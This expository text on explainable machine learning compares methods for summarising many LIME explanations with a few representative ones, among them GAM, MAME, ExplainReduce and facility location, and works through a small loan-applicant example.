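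The distance in step 2 can be misleading for LIME explanations, however. For every two features that the explanations rank in opposite order, GAM adds a penalty equal to the product of all four weights involved. If one explanation gives A and B weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and another gives them 0.45 and 0.55, the distance is 0.061. If the weights are 0.93 and 0.07 in one and 0.05 and 0.95 in the other, the distance is only 0.003, although the disagreement is far greater. When two explanations share no features, every product is zero and so is the distance, so GAM would treat the approved applicants a1 and a2 as having identical explanations. The alternative distance that Ibrahim and colleagues offer multiplies the weights in the same way. Another measure, such as the straight-line distance between the normalised weights, would be better for grouping explanations limited to K features.

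Ibrahim and colleagues also showed 55 credit modelling practitioners an explanation from GAM and one from SP-LIME, and asked which would let them improve the model more intuitively. The answers split almost equally between GAM, SP-LIME and no preference. A poll this small could miss a modest preference, and it did not test whether either explanation led to a better model.

GAM groups explanations without considering where the inputs lie in feature space, so inputs in the same group may have little in common besides similar explanations. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires each group to occupy its own region of that space. The method places several centres among the inputs and assigns each input to the nearest one. It then recalculates each group's explanations using only that group's data, and moves the centres to make the explanations within a group more alike.

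Recalculating matters because LIME's samples can come from outside the group, as most of them did for Omar. If a group contained only applicants under 21, LIME would draw ages from that group and no longer credit his income. The method still has to find that group, which is difficult when it includes only 3% of applicants.

CoSP also starts from LIME's explanations, but it selects the important inputs and features together instead of fixing the feature importances first.

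### Fusing explanations into a tree

GAM groups explanations after LIME has finished. Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, instead fit all the explanations at once and gradually pull them together. Their method, MAME, minimises:

Σ_i Σ_z π_i(z) · (f(z) − g_i(z))² + Σ_i α_i ‖θ_i‖₁ + β Σ_(i<j) w_ij ‖θ_i − θ_j‖₂

The first term is LIME's weighted squared error, summed over the perturbed samples z around every input i. The second term keeps few of surrogate g_i's coefficients θ_i nonzero, as the Lasso does. The third term penalises differences between the coefficients of linked inputs, where w_ij sets the strength of the link.

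When β is 0, each input has its own explanation, as in LIME. As β increases, the coefficients of linked inputs become equal and the inputs merge into groups, until a single explanation covers the whole dataset. The merges form a tree. A person willing to read four explanations can use the level of the tree with four groups.

The links determine what the groups have in common. In their tests on public datasets, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues sorted the inputs by prediction and linked each one only to its neighbours in that order. Only adjacent groups can then merge, so each group covers an unbroken band of predictions. Four such groups would span the range from clear refusals to clear approvals, which feature coverage doesn't ensure.

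Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues compared MAME with SP-LIME and a two-step method that groups finished LIME explanations. They recruited 30 data scientists, ten for each method. The model to be explained was a random forest that used 22 financial features to predict whether loan applicants would repay. Each participant saw four explanations meant to summarise the forest. Then, for each of ten new applicants, they chose the most similar of the four groups and guessed the forest's predicted probability.

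Participants chose the right group about 70% of the time with MAME, but less than 30% of the time on average with either of the other methods. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The mean squared error of their probability estimates was also much lower with MAME, at about 0.036, or a typical error of 19 percentage points.

The difference in choosing groups is large enough to be convincing even with ten people per method. But the task was to sort applicants into groups, and submodular pick doesn't produce groups, so the researchers had to build four from its picks. The study is strong evidence for MAME as a summary of a dataset, but weaker evidence about which four explanations would best expose a flaw in the model.

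They also measured how well a few explanations reproduce the black box on new inputs, using for each the explanation that belongs to the nearest training input. With neural networks as black boxes and a small number of explanations, MAME had a higher R² than SP-LIME on all five datasets. The settings probably exaggerate the gap, because each explanation used only ten perturbed samples, compared with LIME's default of 5,000, and one dataset had 128 features. MAME can pool the samples of all the inputs in a group, whereas SP-LIME fits each explanation to only ten.

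### Covering inputs by prediction error

A surrogate fitted near one input may also predict the black box's output well for many other inputs. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) uses this to choose a few surrogates that can replace hundreds. The method starts with a loss matrix, with one row per surrogate and one column per input. Each entry is that surrogate's error in predicting the black box's output for that input.

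The four loan applicants show how this differs from the explanation matrix. Suppose each surrogate has an intercept that makes it exact for its own applicant. The surrogate for a1 is then 0.32 + 0.4 · f1 + 0.4 · f2. For d1 it predicts 0.68, while the black box's output is 0.10, so the squared error is 0.336. The full matrix is:

| Surrogate fitted to | Error for a1 | Error for a2 | Error for d1 | Error for d2 |
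|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.336 | 0.160 |
| a2 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.504 | 0.240 |
| d1 | 0.865 | 0.810 | 0 | 0.001 |
| d2 | 0.810 | 0.757 | 0.001 | 0 |

ExplainReduce offers three objectives for choosing a set from this matrix:

- **Maximum coverage** counts the inputs for which at least one chosen surrogate has an error of no more than ε. With ε = 0.01, a1 and a2 cover only the two approvals, while a1 and d1 cover all four applicants.
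- **Minimum loss** takes the lowest error among the chosen surrogates for each input and averages these. The average is 0.124 for a1 and a2, and 0.0003 for a1 and d1.
- **Balanced** adds the coverage to the proportional reduction in loss from a baseline, with weights λ and 1 − λ. The default for λ is 0.5.

All three would include a refusal, because a surrogate for an approval predicts refusals badly. Unlike feature coverage, the matrix uses the intercepts and the signs of the weights.

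Seppäläinen and colleagues use the same greedy procedure as submodular pick and prove that the 63% guarantee holds for each objective. For the loss, the guarantee applies to the reduction from the baseline, so if the baseline is 0.40 and the best set reaches 0.04, the greedy set might only reach 0.17, more than four times as high. Results were better in tests with 100 LIME explanations and five picks. Greedy coverage averaged 97–99% of the best possible, and the greedy loss was 1.25 to 2.1 times the lowest possible on the training inputs. On new inputs, the ratio was at most 1.2.

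ExplainReduce was tested on twelve tabular datasets, using several explanation methods and black boxes that included random forests and neural networks. On most of the datasets, five surrogates predicted the black box's outputs for new inputs about as well as the full set of 500, and sometimes better. Using more than five brought little further improvement. Choosing surrogates by any of the objectives also worked better than choosing them at random.

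Five surrogates can beat 500, probably because of how the method assigns surrogates to new inputs. It uses the surrogate that belongs to the nearest training input. In the full set, that surrogate fits one point and may be poor even a short distance away. The five selected surrogates had already predicted many inputs well.

The comparison of ExplainReduce with submodular pick on the Adult census data used LIME's explanations of a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. ExplainReduce matched or beat submodular pick on three measures: loss on the training inputs, loss on new inputs, and coverage. Both methods finished in seconds, while the integer program of Li and colleagues took hundreds of seconds or more. However, a single linear model fitted to the whole dataset had a lower loss on new inputs than the complete set of local explanations. It was within the tolerance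 for only about 60% of the data, but its lower loss is a reason to try one global surrogate before combining several local ones when the goal is to imitate a model.

Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores how the data are distributed in space. The inputs assigned to one surrogate can be scattered over the whole dataset, which makes it hard to say which kind of applicant that surrogate describes. The method also chooses surrogates rather than inputs, so an applicant whose explanation predicts many others well may not be typical, and two chosen applicants can still be close together.

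### Rewarding spread directly

Facility location gets its name from the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Applied to this task, it looks for picks such that every input is similar to at least one of them:

F(V) = Σ_i max_(j in V) s(i, j)

V is the set of picks, and s(i, j) is the similarity between inputs i and j. Each input contributes only its similarity to the closest pick, so picking a near-duplicate of an existing pick adds almost nothing. Picking an outlier also adds little, because few other inputs are close to it.

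For the four applicants, let the similarity be 1 minus half the straight-line distance, since two points on four scales from 0 to 1 are at most 2 apart. The greedy procedure starts with a2, which has the highest total similarity to all four applicants, 3.07. Adding a1 next would gain only 0.08, while adding d1 or d2 would gain 0.51, so the second pick is a refusal.

Facility location can also take far less computing time than submodular pick, because it doesn't need explanations to choose inputs. It needs only the inputs' values and perhaps the black box's prediction for each. A user can choose five inputs first and run LIME only on those. For a classifier as slow as Inception, that cuts the computing time from about a week to 50 minutes.

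Recent evidence for it comes from a different task, choosing training documents to explain a language model's output. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* compares ways to pick ten documents from a list ranked by estimated relevance to one output. It scores each selection by how closely a combination of the documents' gradients reproduces the gradient of the output. A document's gradient describes how training on that document would change the model. The score is in decibels. At 0 decibels, the selected documents are no better than using none, and each 10 decibels above that divides the squared error by ten.

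When documents were ranked by the number of words they shared with the output, the top ten scored 22.2 decibels. Facility location alone scored 15.5, and an equal mixture of the two scored 30.0, with a squared error about one-sixth that of the top ten. With two rankings based on gradients, facility location raised the score from between −22 and −23 decibels to between −19 and −20, still well below the −2.6 scored by ten random documents. Facility location chose only from the top 100 documents in each ranking, so it could improve the score only a little when those documents were poor.

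These results concern documents behind one output, not inputs that represent a whole model, and no people judged the selections. They still suggest that spread works best when combined with a good measure of relevance. For LIME, feature coverage could be that measure.

### Adding distances to feature coverage

A combined objective can reward all three kinds of variety:

U(V) = λ₁ · c(V) / c(all) + λ₂ · F_values(V) / n + λ₃ · F_predictions(V) / n

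The first term is feature coverage as a share of the total importance. The other two apply facility location to the feature values and to the predictions, with n as the number of candidates. Each term therefore lies between 0 and 1, and the weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set how much each counts. For probabilities, a simple measure of similarity is 1 minus the absolute difference between two predictions.

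With equal weights of 1, the greedy procedure still picks a1 first. The gains for the second pick are:

| Candidate | Gain in feature coverage | Gain in spread of values | Gain in spread of predictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a2 | 0.456 | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.497 |
| d1 | 0.212 | 0.133 | 0.400 | 0.745 |
| d2 | 0.212 | 0.133 | 0.400 | 0.745 |

The second pick is now a refusal, but the pair covers only 76% of the total importance instead of all of it, and the reader no longer learns that the model uses f3. If feature coverage had slightly more than twice the weight of each of the other terms, the procedure would select a1 and a2 again. A user can run the selection with several sets of weights, without any extra calls to the black box, and see which picks remain.

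The greedy guarantee still holds because each term is monotone and submodular, and so is any sum of such terms with non-negative weights. Seppäläinen and colleagues use the same argument for their balanced objective. The guarantee applies only to U as a whole, so a single term, such as the spread of predictions, could still be well below its own maximum.

Some natural measures of diversity don't have these properties. Adding an input can increase the total distance between the picks by more when the set is larger. Adding d2 to a1 increases the total by 1.00, but adding d2 to a1 and a2 increases it by 2.01. The smallest distance between two picks can fall when the set grows. It is 1.01 for a2 and d2, and adding a1 reduces it to 0.14.

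| Term in the objective | Gain from an input as the set grows | Can another pick lower it? | Does the 63% proof apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of every input to its closest pick | Shrinks or stays the same | No | Yes |
| Largest chosen weight for each feature, times its importance | Shrinks or stays the same | No | Yes |
| Total distance between picks | Grows | No | No |
| Smallest distance between picks | Can shrink or grow | Yes | No |
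| Penalty for each pair of similar picks | Shrinks or stays the same | Yes | No |

Greedy selection can still work well when the proof doesn't apply, but there is then no general limit on how far it falls short of the best possible selection. The proof also doesn't cover the mixture of ranking and facility location in the language model experiments, because that mixture multiplies powers of the two quantities instead of adding them.

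The method in the second row of the table addresses the problem of tiny weights. It bases a feature's contribution on its largest weight among the picks, so a weight of 0.001 no longer covers the feature completely. Using separate columns for positive and negative weights also keeps the guarantee.

The simplest way to ensure that both outcomes appear is to divide the budget between approvals and refusals and run submodular pick on each. The guarantee then holds within each class, although the two runs may cover some of the same features.

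### Choosing by purpose

Feature coverage is still the best choice for finding spurious features. It is the only one of these objectives that people have used to catch misleading words, as in the newsgroups experiments. Giving positive and negative weights separate columns is better when a user suspects that a feature helps one class and wrongly counts against another. Spread in feature values is less useful here because it can select an unusual input whose explanation contains nothing new.

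Facility location over feature values and predictions is better for showing typical cases. The user can then run LIME on only the chosen inputs. A lender who has to give refused applicants a reason should choose only from the refusals. If readers also need to know how common each kind of case is, the user can assign every input to its closest pick and report the size of each group.

Imitating the black box requires an objective based on prediction error, such as ExplainReduce's balanced objective. Testing the imitation fairly means scoring the chosen surrogates on new inputs and assigning each input to a surrogate by a rule that doesn't use the black box's output. Choosing the surrogate with the lowest error for each input would make the set look better than it is, because that error can't be computed without calling the black box.
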